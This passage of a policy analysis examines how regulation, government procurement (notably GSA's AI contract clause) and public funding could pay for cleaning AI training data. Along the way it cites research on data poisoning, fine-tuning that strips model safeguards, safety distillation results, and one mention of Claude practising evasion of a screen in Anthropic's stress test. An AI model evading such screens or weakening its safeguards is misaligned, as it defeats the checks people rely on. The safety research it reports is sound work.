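A recent amendment may also affect image generators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It gives developers another reason to remove abuse images from training data, and perhaps to keep adult pornography apart from photographs of children. But the ban applies to what a system produces, so the operator of a hosted generator might comply mainly by filtering the output.

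### High-risk products and their suppliers

The maker of a high-risk product has to meet stricter standards. High-risk uses include hiring, credit assessment and some medical devices. The Act requires the maker to use suitable training data and, where appropriate, to protect the product against data poisoning, including in components that somebody else pre-trained. If the health app that omits allergies because of a planted document counts as a high-risk medical device, its maker could breach the poisoning requirement even though it has never seen the data that contained the document.

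The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will provide. This could give a fine-tuner some of the access that standard contracts deny it. However, the Act does not assign the cost of extra tests or curation, and the agreed assistance might be only a link to existing documentation.

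Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this duty, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The rule seems hard to apply to a model that thousands of people have downloaded without contacting its developer. The Act separately requires the original provider of an AI system to help companies that turn it into a high-risk one. However, the provider does not have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly stated that nobody may change the system in that way. Google Cloud's ban on clinical uses of its generative AI resembles such a statement.

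These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply to many products from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators fast-tracked the change to take effect before the original deadline. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring. For AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

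Until then, the Act's requirements apply mainly to base-model developers. An upstream rule doesn't reduce safety in either economic model, though a rule that requires only documentation may not raise it much. When the downstream rules take effect, a fine-tuner using a smaller base model will have to meet safety standards, while its supplier will mostly have to provide information. This resembles the arrangement that backfires in the revenue-sharing game.

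The effect would probably be weaker in practice than in the example, because a general-purpose model also has customers outside the high-risk categories, and a developer that neglected safety would disappoint them too. The effect would be strongest for a specialised base model whose customers nearly all sell high-risk products.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a model developer

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can take on the duties of a base-model developer. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The company then has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

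Few fine-tuners will come close to using a third as much training as the base model. For the model that Tice and colleagues built, a third would be about 183 billion tokens, more than 40 times the number in all the example conversations in its post-training. The longest attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used about 0.05% as many tokens as the base training.

The threshold saves small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on cheap improvements to finished models, such as teaching them to use a web browser. Most of these improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A company could therefore make a model much more capable, or remove its safeguards,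 while staying far below the one-third threshold.

### Whether to regulate fine-tuners directly

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model, including by building software around it. They argue that if a law regulates only the original developer, the regulator may be unable to act against a fine-tuner who removes a safeguard. A base-model developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

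Regulating fine-tuners directly would close that gap and make clear to responsible ones what the law requires. Even a simple duty to register would help governments learn who modifies models and how. But there are thousands of fine-tuners, from individuals to multinationals, and compliance costs are hardest for the small ones to bear. Some would leave the market and others would ignore the law, which a regulator could not easily enforce against so many. Fine-tuners may also damage a safeguard without knowing it, or lack the access needed to repair it.

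The main alternative is to make base-model developers plan for modifications. The law could require them to test how the model behaves after fine-tuning, vet customers, monitor their hosted services for dangerous training data, or limit how much customers can change the model. It could also require a safety margin, so that the model remains acceptable after likely changes. Such a rule would give developers a reason to pay for data curation whose effects survive fine-tuning. However, Williams and colleagues point out that many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models. For hosted models, the measures could lead to intrusive monitoring or give developers an excuse to forbid useful changes.

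Governments could also clarify how negligence law applies to fine-tuners, or publish voluntary guidance. Either would avoid a large new system of regulation. But a lawsuit comes only after the harm, and fine-tuners with little money or expertise may not follow the guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance first and requiring base-model developers to account for likely modifications. They would add duties for fine-tuners only if evidence of harm justified them. In 2025 they found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible.

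The proposed duties would apply only to someone who modified a model that the law already covered, and who either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to believe that the modification created an unacceptable risk. That fine-tuner would have to register and show either that the risk had not risen to an unacceptable level or that they had taken effective measures against it.

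In the economic models, a fixed floor backfires because it requires the fine-tuner to make up for whatever the developer has left out. A duty not to make the model more dangerous has the advantage of leaving the developer responsible for the original faults. But it does not make anyone repair a base model that was unsafe from the start, so it has to accompany a duty on the developer.

### State laws in the United States

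California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A fine-tuner appears to count only its own computation, so nearly all fine-tuners fall outside the law.

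The California law requires developers to explain how they reduce these risks, but it does not require them to filter their data. A developer could commit to filtering in its published plan, and the state could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer broke that commitment. The penalty gives developers a reason to keep their promises, though it may also discourage them from making precise ones.

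The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on the same day. It defines developers and deployers separately but bans both from pursuing certain purposes, such as encouraging suicide or producing child sexual abuse material. The state has to show intent, and a developer is not liable merely because someone else used its system in a forbidden way. During an investigation, the attorney general can ask for a general description of the training data. But a developer that carelessly left dangerous material in that data would not have violated these bans, so the law gives developers little reason to spend more on curation.

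## Moving the cost through procurement

Governments can also influence training data as customers. Most fine-tuners buy too little to negotiate a developer's standard terms, but a government that buys for hundreds of agencies can write its own. If a developer cleans its data to win that business, everyone else who builds on the model benefits too.

### Five committed buyers out of ten

In the example with ten fine-tuners, prevention costs the developer $40 million and saves each fine-tuner a $6 million repair. If the developer can normally collect 40% of that saving through its fee, it would get an extra $2.4 million from each ordinary buyer. Ten such buyers would bring in $24 million, which is less than prevention costs, so the developer would leave the defect in.

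Now suppose that, before training begins, some of the buyers promise to pay their full saving of 6 if the developer prevents the defect.

| Committed buyers | They pay | The others pay | Total | Developer's gain after spending 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 | −16 |
| 4 | 24 | 14.4 | 38.4 | −1.6 |
| 5 | 30 | 12 | 42 | 2 |

If five buyers commit, the developer does the work. The other five each pay 2.4 for the same clean model and keep 3.6 of their saving. The committed buyers keep none of theirs, though they could lower their offer to just over 5.6 each and still persuade the developer.

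Separate companies would struggle to arrange this, because each would rather be one of the five that save 3.6. A single buyer that makes half the purchases avoids this problem. A government might even pay more than it saves. If it made only three of the ten purchases, it would have to pay 23.2 to save itself 18, a loss of 5.2. But prevention would save everyone together 20 more than it cost, so a government that counted other people's gains could reasonably accept that loss.

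No government is likely to account for half the demand for a leading general-purpose model, though public hospitals might account for half the demand for a specialised medical one. The example also assumes that ordinary buyers know the developer did the work. If they can't tell, they pay nothing extra, and seven buyers have to commit instead of five. A large buyer could therefore make the scheme cheaper by testing the model and publishing the results.

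When the government buys a finished product from a fine-tuner, it has no contract with the base-model developer, so its requirements have to reach the developer through the fine-tuner. Government contracts often do this with a flow-down clause, a term that a supplier must pass on to its own suppliers.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the federal government can use. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for buying AI, 552.239-7001. The draft released on 6 March, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for AI capabilities. It put upstream companies in a single category, "service provider", meaning any firm that provides, operates or licenses an AI system but is not a party to the government contract. The prime contractor, which signs that contract, was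 responsible for the service provider's compliance. A company selling a health app to a veterans' hospital would have been responsible for the compliance of its base model's developer.

On 17 June, GSA published a proposed revision for comment, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which covered only large language models that process government data. Crowell & Moring explains in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that the revision replaced the March draft's service provider with four roles. The developer designs, trains or makes available the base model, the operator hosts and runs it, the integrator adapts it to a particular use, and the service provider delivers the finished application. A fine-tuner would usually be an integrator, and often also a service provider.

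Each role had its own flow-down clause. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that a company with several roles would have had to accept several clauses. The prime contractor would have had to choose and oversee all these companies carefully. It could have shown compliance by passing the terms on or by collecting attestations, which are signed statements that a supplier has met the requirements. It would have had to report a breach anywhere in the chain within 72 hours of learning about it.

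The trade group PSC (2026) called the flow-down terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A company that downloads such a model usually has no negotiated contract with the developer, so it has no contract to add a clause to. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

The final version largely follows Nvidia's principle. GSA removed the four roles. It now defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data in connection with the contract, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. The flow-down terms apply to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model.

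| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream companies covered | Any service provider | Four roles, including the model's developer | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Prime contractor's responsibility | Answers for its service providers' compliance | Due diligence, plus flow-down terms or attestations | "Best efforts" to vet subcontractors, and overall responsibility for the clause |
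| Choice of training data | Not mentioned | Must not be a means of adding partisan bias | "Reasonable efforts" to train for accuracy and objectivity |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | A cap, with the percentage left blank | 25% of the affected order |

GSA's final AI clause is in force as a class deviation, a change to the agency's purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that lists such deviations, lets contracting staff use the new wording immediately. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes the rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

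### What GSA asks about training data

GSA asks for very little information about how a developer curated its training data. Its clause mainly protects the government's own data. Under both drafts, for example, suppliers could not use that data to train models for other customers and had to delete it when the contract ended.

The March draft let the government request existing documents, such as a system card and a list of known biases and limitations. It did not require a developer to have filters or to describe them. The June draft mentioned "training data selection" only in a list of methods that a contractor must not use to introduce partisan or ideological judgements. It also allowed contractors to withhold trade secrets, and a developer might well have claimed that its filtering methods were secret.

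The final clause requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. This could encourage a developer to remove unreliable sources, but the developer could comply without removing any abuse images or papers on making pathogens more dangerous.

The new definition of a subcontractor matters more. If a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the model's developer never handles government data, so the flow-down terms don't apply to the developer. The June draft gave developers a clause of their own. Nvidia's principle makes sense for protecting government records, but for curation it leaves out the developer, the only company that can filter the pretraining data. The developer finished that work before the government had any data to protect.

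One exception in the final clause does depend on training data. Contractors do not have to pass requirements about foreign control down to a "fully open model", whose training data and code must be public along with its weights. Models with only public weights do not qualify. The exception rewards developers for publishing their data, whether or not the data is clean, but publication at least lets outsiders look for faults, as Thiel did with LAION-5B.

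The clause also provides no extra payment for safer data, such as the 6 that committed buyers pay in the example. The government has sometimes used its bargaining power to get a low price instead. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply its business version of ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year.

The penalties are a weak substitute. Under both drafts, a contractor had to pay to decommission a system only if the government ended the contract because the system was not truthful and neutral. The final clause caps this payment at 25% of the affected order. On orders worth $20 million, the contractor would pay at most $5 million, an eighth of what prevention costs in the example. It might be unable to recover any of that from the developer.

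The government's right to test models is more promising. The government can run automated assessments of a model's safety, bias and truthfulness. Under both drafts, it could keep its test questions secret, which would stop developers from training their models to pass. If it also keeps the results secret, other buyers can't learn from them.

Suppliers must also report, within seven days, any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. The March draft required suppliers to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a replacement model for 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor versions) before the old one was withdrawn. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers ask for a similar arrangement. A fine-tuner could use that time to check how safe the new model is after fine-tuning.

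Under the March draft, any model customised for the government under the contract was for the government's exclusive use, and the supplier had to delete it when the contract ended unless told otherwise. If the government had paid for extra safety training in such a model, the other five buyers in the example would have gained nothing. The restriction would not have applied to a cleaner base model supplied to everyone.

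### Limits on refusals

GSA released the March draft after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Under the draft, an AI system would not be allowed to refuse to produce an answer or analysis because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". Baker Botts concluded that this overrode suppliers' safety policies, but GSA added that the rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

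The effect would have depended on how a supplier made its model safe. A supplier that blocked questions about pathogens with a separate filter could have switched the filter off for government users without changing the model. It could apparently have kept refusals trained into the weights, although the wording was open to dispute. A model whose pretraining data omitted the dangerous papers would lack the information to answer, so its failure to answer would not be a refusal.

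The draft would therefore have made filters on requests and answers less useful in federal sales, and pretraining filters relatively more attractive. But an agency that wanted those answers could have bought a less carefully filtered model from a competitor. A developer might also have left the pretraining data for its next model unfiltered to avoid losing such customers.

The June draft kept the limit on refusals and the protection against retraining, but it narrowed the government's licence from "any lawful Government purpose" to the work described in the contract. That change would have made it harder for an agency to buy a model for paperwork and then demand help with something more dangerous.

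### Federal guidance and the EU's model clauses

The GSA clause carries out a wider federal policy. An executive order of July 2025 barred agencies from buying AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". In December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, issued memorandum M-26-04 on buying language models. Crowell & Moring says the memorandum imposes transparency, documentation and disclosure obligations on contractors.

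Under the guidance, agencies ask suppliers for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. A buyer could learn something from a good card about how the developer chose its data. But the guidance is meant to show whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, and it sets no minimum standard for removing illegal or dangerous material.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI come closer to a rule on curation. They are voluntary terms that a public body can attach to a contract, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version follows the AI Act's rules on data for high-risk products, so the supplier has to manage how it collects, labels and cleans its training data and examine the data for bias. It does not list hazards that the supplier must filter out.

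These terms have the same weakness as others that start with the finished product, because the supplier that signs them may be a fine-tuner that knows only what the base-model developer has published. The clauses also leave the price to the main contract, so they don't ensure that anyone pays the developer for better data. Each public body decides for itself whether to use them, so a developer that refuses may lose one contract at a time instead of half its customers.

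### Resellers and small suppliers

Many government contractors resell or adapt a model that someone else developed. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, writing on behalf of companies that sell commercial products to the government, objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such contractors lack the "technical access or contractual leverage" to make a developer comply. The June draft of the clause took precedence over the contractor's commercial terms, but it could not change the developer's contract with the contractor.

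The Coalition gave the example of a contractor that has to state, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether the developer has configured the model to comply with foreign laws. Developers typically don't share that information. A reseller would find it even harder to say how many dangerous documents a filter missed.

The Coalition asked for a safe harbour to protect contractors from liability when a developer refused to cooperate. This would be fair to the contractor, but the developer would then lose nothing by refusing. Without a safe harbour, the contractor carries a risk it cannot reduce, so it will probably raise its price or stop bidding. GSA's final "best efforts" standard leaves room for dispute over how hard a contractor must press a developer that can ignore it.

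Dealing with the developer directly would work better. GSA could publish a list of base models whose developers had accepted terms on data curation, and contractors could choose from the list. A developer that refused would lose the federal business of all its resellers at once. GSA would still need reliable evidence about training data, which buyers have trouble getting, but it could pay for one audit instead of expecting every reseller to arrange its own.

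That would also reduce the cost of compliance, which PSC warned could be disproportionate. If reading the clause, collecting attestations and keeping records cost $300,000 a year, that would be 15% of revenue for a contractor with $2 million in federal sales and 0.15% for one with $200 million. A single attestation from the developer that every contractor could reuse would remove part of this fixed cost. GSA has already reduced the burden somewhat by excluding AI tools that contractors use only internally.

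Losing small contractors would also make upstream curation harder to fund. If two of the ten fine-tuners left, six of the remaining eight would have to commit before the developer acted. If four left, curation would cost more than the remaining six would otherwise spend on repairs.

### When the buyer wants something else

A buyer powerful enough to change a developer's training data may not use that power for safety. The federal rules on language models began with concerns about political bias, and the only concern stated in the June draft about the choice of training data was partisan or ideological influence. If a developer removed material on a disputed subject to satisfy the government, that material would also be missing for every other customer of the same model.

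GSA cut most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" from the final clause after two rounds of comments. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’*. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the wording on objectivity to pressure a supplier, though less easily than under the drafts.

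Vague terms are also a poor basis for spending money on data. A developer can measure whether its filter catches 95% of the dangerous papers in a test set, but it cannot know what a future official will consider ideological. It may instead adjust the model's instructions after each complaint. This is cheaper than changing the pretraining data, but it doesn't help fine-tuners who start from the base model.

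Some agencies may have good reasons to want the material a safety filter removes. A laboratory working on defences against biological weapons might need a model that can answer questions about those weapons. A developer could sell every customer the filtered model and also give the laboratory the kind of restricted database that O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

A government that wants safer data still has to make a promise the developer can rely on. In the example, five buyers commit before the developer spends its 40. But under the final GSA clause, the government can suspend its use of a model at any time, and GSA can withdraw the clause itself. A developer deciding what to remove from its next model's training data would need a signed order, with a price and a test it could run in advance.

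## Sharing the cost through public funding and reusable safety work

A government can also pay for curation without buying the model. It could give a base-model developer a grant, or pay someone to build a filter that every developer can use. Keyword lists, trained classifiers, labelled examples and cleaned datasets are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. For example, O'Brien and colleagues in 2025 and Shang and colleagues a year later both used the expert biology papers that had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble.

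A developer that reuses a finished filter avoids the labelling and about half of the pipeline's computation. It still has to run the filter on its own data, and it has to train a second model if it wants to measure the filter's effect.

### Closing the gap with a grant

In the example with ten fine-tuners, prevention costs the developer $40 million and saves its customers $60 million in repairs. If the developer captures 40% of the saving, it collects $24 million, so a $16 million grant lets it break even. The fine-tuners keep the other $36 million of the saving. Subtracting the $16 million that taxpayers spend leaves a net gain of $20 million.

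| Case | Developer collects | Grant needed | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuners bear the whole loss | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| Same, but the model is a free download | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| The public bears 5 of each loss of 8 | 12 | 28 | 40 |

When the public bears most of the harm, fine-tuners pay little for prevention, so the grant has to be larger, but the gain is larger too.

The government could recover the 16 by taxing each fine-tuner 1.6. Each would then pay 4, including the fee of 2.4, and avoid a repair costing 6. Tsoy similarly suggests that taxes on the companies in the market could fund part of a subsidy to the developer. Voluntary payments fail because each fine-tuner can leave the others to pay, and a tax prevents this. A tax works less well for downloaded models because the government would first have to find their users.

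### Subsidising the developer or the fine-tuners

Tsoy concludes that who should receive a subsidy depends on who is still adding safety data. Subsidising fine-tuners makes products safer if they are still adding it. If they have stopped because the developer already does enough, only subsidising the developer makes products safer.

The earlier case with a safety target of 6 illustrates the difference. The table applies the same formulas, with β = 1, to a subsidy that covers half the cost of each example. Total spending includes the subsidy.

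| Who receives the subsidy | Developer's examples | Examples per fine-tuner | Safety level | Total spending | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.25 | 3.5 | 6 | 40.25 | 0 |
| The developer | 25 | 1 | 6 | 34 | 12 |
| The fine-tuners | 1.6 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 73 | 36 |

Subsidising the developer removes duplicated work but leaves the products no safer, because the fine-tuners still stop at a safety level of 6. Subsidising the fine-tuners does make the products safer, but at a high cost. Each of the developer's examples now saves its customers only half as much, so the developer does less of the safety work and the fine-tuners do more. Reaching a safety level of 8.5 would have cost 59 instead of 73 if the developer had supplied 25 examples.

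Fine-tuners have no substitute for a pretraining filter, so subsidies for that kind of work should go to the developer. Covering half the cost of the work would improve safety as much as using liability to double the companies' avoidable accident costs, without reducing their profits.

### Subsidies for computing power

Several Chinese cities already subsidise AI companies' computing costs. Qian and colleagues report that Beijing offers 100 million yuan a year and covers up to 30% of a company's costs, while Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan and covers up to 50%.

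The economic model has one base-model developer and two competing fine-tuners, which upload data to the developer's machines. When the government pays part of the developer's computing cost for fine-tuning, the developer lowers its price, the fine-tuners train on more data, and their products improve. Consumer surplus, the value customers receive beyond what they pay, always rises.

The increase exceeds the subsidy only when computing and data preparation are both fairly cheap. If preparing data is expensive, cheaper computing leads to little extra training. Beyond a certain rate, raising the subsidy further costs the government more than it adds for consumers.

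Qian and colleagues also find that stronger quality competition between fine-tuners always benefits consumers, though it reduces the fine-tuners' profits. Stronger price competition benefits consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. When both are cheap, fine-tuners would otherwise invest heavily in quality, but thinner margins reduce that investment so much that consumers lose more from worse products than they gain from lower prices.

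None of this measures safety. A subsidy that encouraged more fine-tuning could reduce it, since training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. But the point about data preparation probably applies to curation too. O'Brien and colleagues needed expert material worth far more than the chip time for a filtering run, so subsidised chips would mainly have helped with their repeated training runs. A funder that wants more developers to filter their data should pay for labels first.

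### Copying safety from a small model

A developer may be able to reuse another model's safety as well as its filters. Shang and colleagues used SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on rewritten web text, as the teacher for an ordinary student model of the same design.

The student model writes its own answers to prompts from SafeLM's safety data. At each step, the teacher model calculates its own probability for each of the student's 16 most probable next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student also trains on ordinary example conversations, which helps it keep its general abilities.

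The team then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and measured the average attack success rate before and after.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| Ordinary model with safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| Student supervised by SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |

Fine-tuning raised the student's rate by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points for the model with only safety post-training. The student kept most of the teacher's resistance but not the teacher's poor scores on knowledge and reasoning.

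The method needed both a teacher trained for safety during pretraining and a student that learned from its own answers. With a teacher that had only safety post-training, the student's rate reached 15.82% after fine-tuning. It reached 15.47% when the student learned from SafeLM's text instead of its own answers. A likely reason is that a student trained only on the teacher's good answers is never corrected on its own bad ones.

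SafeLM also helped larger models from another family, though less. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 11.57% instead of 18.74% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and 11.86% instead of 16.66% for one with 8 billion. A funder might therefore pay to pretrain one small safe model and use it to improve much bigger ones.

The copied safety is weaker when a customer trains on harmful data. In a separate test, the team replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful answers. When they replaced 10%, the student complied with 51% of harmful requests and the ordinary model with 57%. At 20% or more, the student had no advantage over the ordinary model, while SafeLM complied with 23% of harmful requests at that level.

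Shang and colleagues tried the same method to remove knowledge from a student model, using one of the biology-filtered models as the teacher. The student, which already knew the biology, scored 31.3% on a test of dangerous knowledge after this training and 32.0% after further training on mathematics. With a standard method of removing knowledge, the score started lower, at 28.1%, but then rose to 36.3%. The student's more stable result came with lower general ability, averaging 51% compared with 57%. The team did not try to restore the knowledge by training on biology papers, an attack that the original filtered models had withstood well.

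The evidence so far comes from one set of experiments with one safety teacher and fairly small models. The method also requires the teacher's safety prompts and its token probabilities. Anyone can calculate those probabilities if the model is downloadable, but a developer that only hosts its model could withhold them.

### Who would pay first

If copying works at scale, the industry could do the expensive work once. Suppose four developers each have ten fine-tuners and can collect 24 from them. None would spend 40 alone to build a safe model. But if one does and the other three copy its safety for 5 each (an illustrative figure), the total cost is 55, and the four developers together collect 96. They could set up a joint fund without public money, in which each pays 13.75 and has a net gain of 10.25.

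A developer that stayed out of the fund and copied the result would gain 19. Two members could keep the fund going, since each would still gain 1.5 after paying 22.5, so every developer would prefer to be one of the two outsiders. The option to copy can also discourage a developer that would otherwise have done the work alone. A developer that could collect 48 from its customers would gain 8 by doing the work itself but 43 by waiting to copy a rival's.

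The members could share the safe model only with contributors, but outsiders' customers would then keep making repairs. A public grant that required the first developer to release the model would avoid this. In the example, a grant of 16 would reduce combined spending to 55, from the 240 spent on forty repairs. The grant might have to be larger, because the first developer could no longer charge as much once its rivals' models were equally safe.

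### Existing shared tools and funds

Public money and donations already pay for some reusable curation work. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, has ten authors, seven of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The cloud company CoreWeave donated chips for developing the filters, and the team released its filtering code and models. Shang and colleagues used only public models and datasets, with support from the US National Science Foundation and other public and philanthropic funders.

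Companies have set up joint funds mainly for related problems. The non-profit Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST, 2025) announced at its launch that its founding partners include Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and several foundations. The initiative raised more than $27 million for free child-safety tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). That is about 40 times the combined cost of the biology project's expert material and pretraining runs, not counting staff. A fund of this size could pay for many labelled datasets and small-scale comparisons, but perhaps not for a single comparison between two leading models.

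Coop, the non-profit's tool for reviewing suspicious content, began as a start-up's commercial product. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) describes how the organisation bought the technology in July 2025 and rebuilt it so that anyone could run it. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that works with Coop and looks for abuse images missing from existing hash lists. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations can use the classifier free if OpenAI approves them. They must be able to review flagged images and report illegal ones.

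These tools mainly check what people upload or generate. Developers could use similar methods on training images, but the tools would not find a planted document or a dangerous biology paper.

Open-source software offers a precedent for sharing repairs, because thousands of companies build on it without paying for its upkeep. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in joint grants for open-source security. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, collects bug reports, removes duplicates and writes fixes. It had produced more than 2,000 fixes for 500 projects by June 2026, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). A similar clearing house could collect fine-tuners' reports of defects in base models, although developers would still have to retrain the models to remove many of those defects.

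Participation in shared safety work can be patchy. Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that the alliance Nvidia launched in July 2026 to build shared defences for AI agents lacked some big names.

### Paying for work already under way

The largest developers already filter their data, so a grant might only replace their own money. If one grant in four changed a developer's decision, the government would spend 64 for each additional clean model instead of 16. The other 48 would go to developers that would have filtered anyway. Developers also know better than officials how much they can collect from customers, and have a reason to understate it. A developer that expected to collect 24 but claimed 10 would receive a grant of 30 instead of 16 and keep the extra 14.

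Funders can reduce this waste by choosing work that developers have the least reason to do themselves, such as building filters for free open-weight models, labeling hazards that nobody has catalogued, and protecting outsiders from harm. They can also require recipients to publish any filter they build and its measured error rate. Even if a company would have built the filter anyway, the public then gets something the company might have kept secret.

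### Shared blind spots

A popular filter's mistakes would recur in every model that relied on it. Suppose each of ten developers uses a filter with a 10% chance of missing a new type of dangerous document. If the filters fail independently, on average one of the ten models will be affected. If the developers all share one filter, the average is the same, but there is a 10% chance that all ten models will be affected. Fine-tuners would then have no clean model to switch to and could not detect the fault by comparing suppliers.

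According to ROOST, the documentation for OpenAI's classifier reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and some demographic groups, and OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. Publishing these gaps helps others cover them with a second tool. ROOST describes the documentation as the first for any classifier of this type. It attributes the lack of earlier documentation to a "tragedy of first movers", in which legal risk and the difficulty of testing discourage everyone from publishing first.

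Public filters are also easier to evade, because anyone who downloads one can practise against it, as Claude did against the screen in Anthropic's stress test. A public funder should therefore pay for several different filters and keep a set of documents secret for testing them. An independent institute could run those tests for every developer, much as OpenAI's documentation proposes shared benchmarking for abuse-image detectors.

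### What a released filter reveals

A filter for dangerous knowledge can also be used to find it. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered pretraining dataset as a precaution. Anyone who had it could compare it with the public original and list what was removed. But running the published filter on the original data would probably produce much the same list, at roughly the cost of the team's own run. The main obstacle to restoring the removed knowledge appears to be finding good training material, so releasing a filter may weaken the protection it provides.

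The risk here is modest because the team used fairly harmless material as a stand-in for dangerous papers. A filter built on real weapons knowledge would need tighter control. The owners of the expert biology papers already make researchers apply for access, and OpenAI approves each organisation that wants its abuse-image classifier. A public institute could give a dangerous-knowledge filter only to developers it had vetted. Small open-weight developers would need a simple way to apply, since they are the least able to pay for their own filter.
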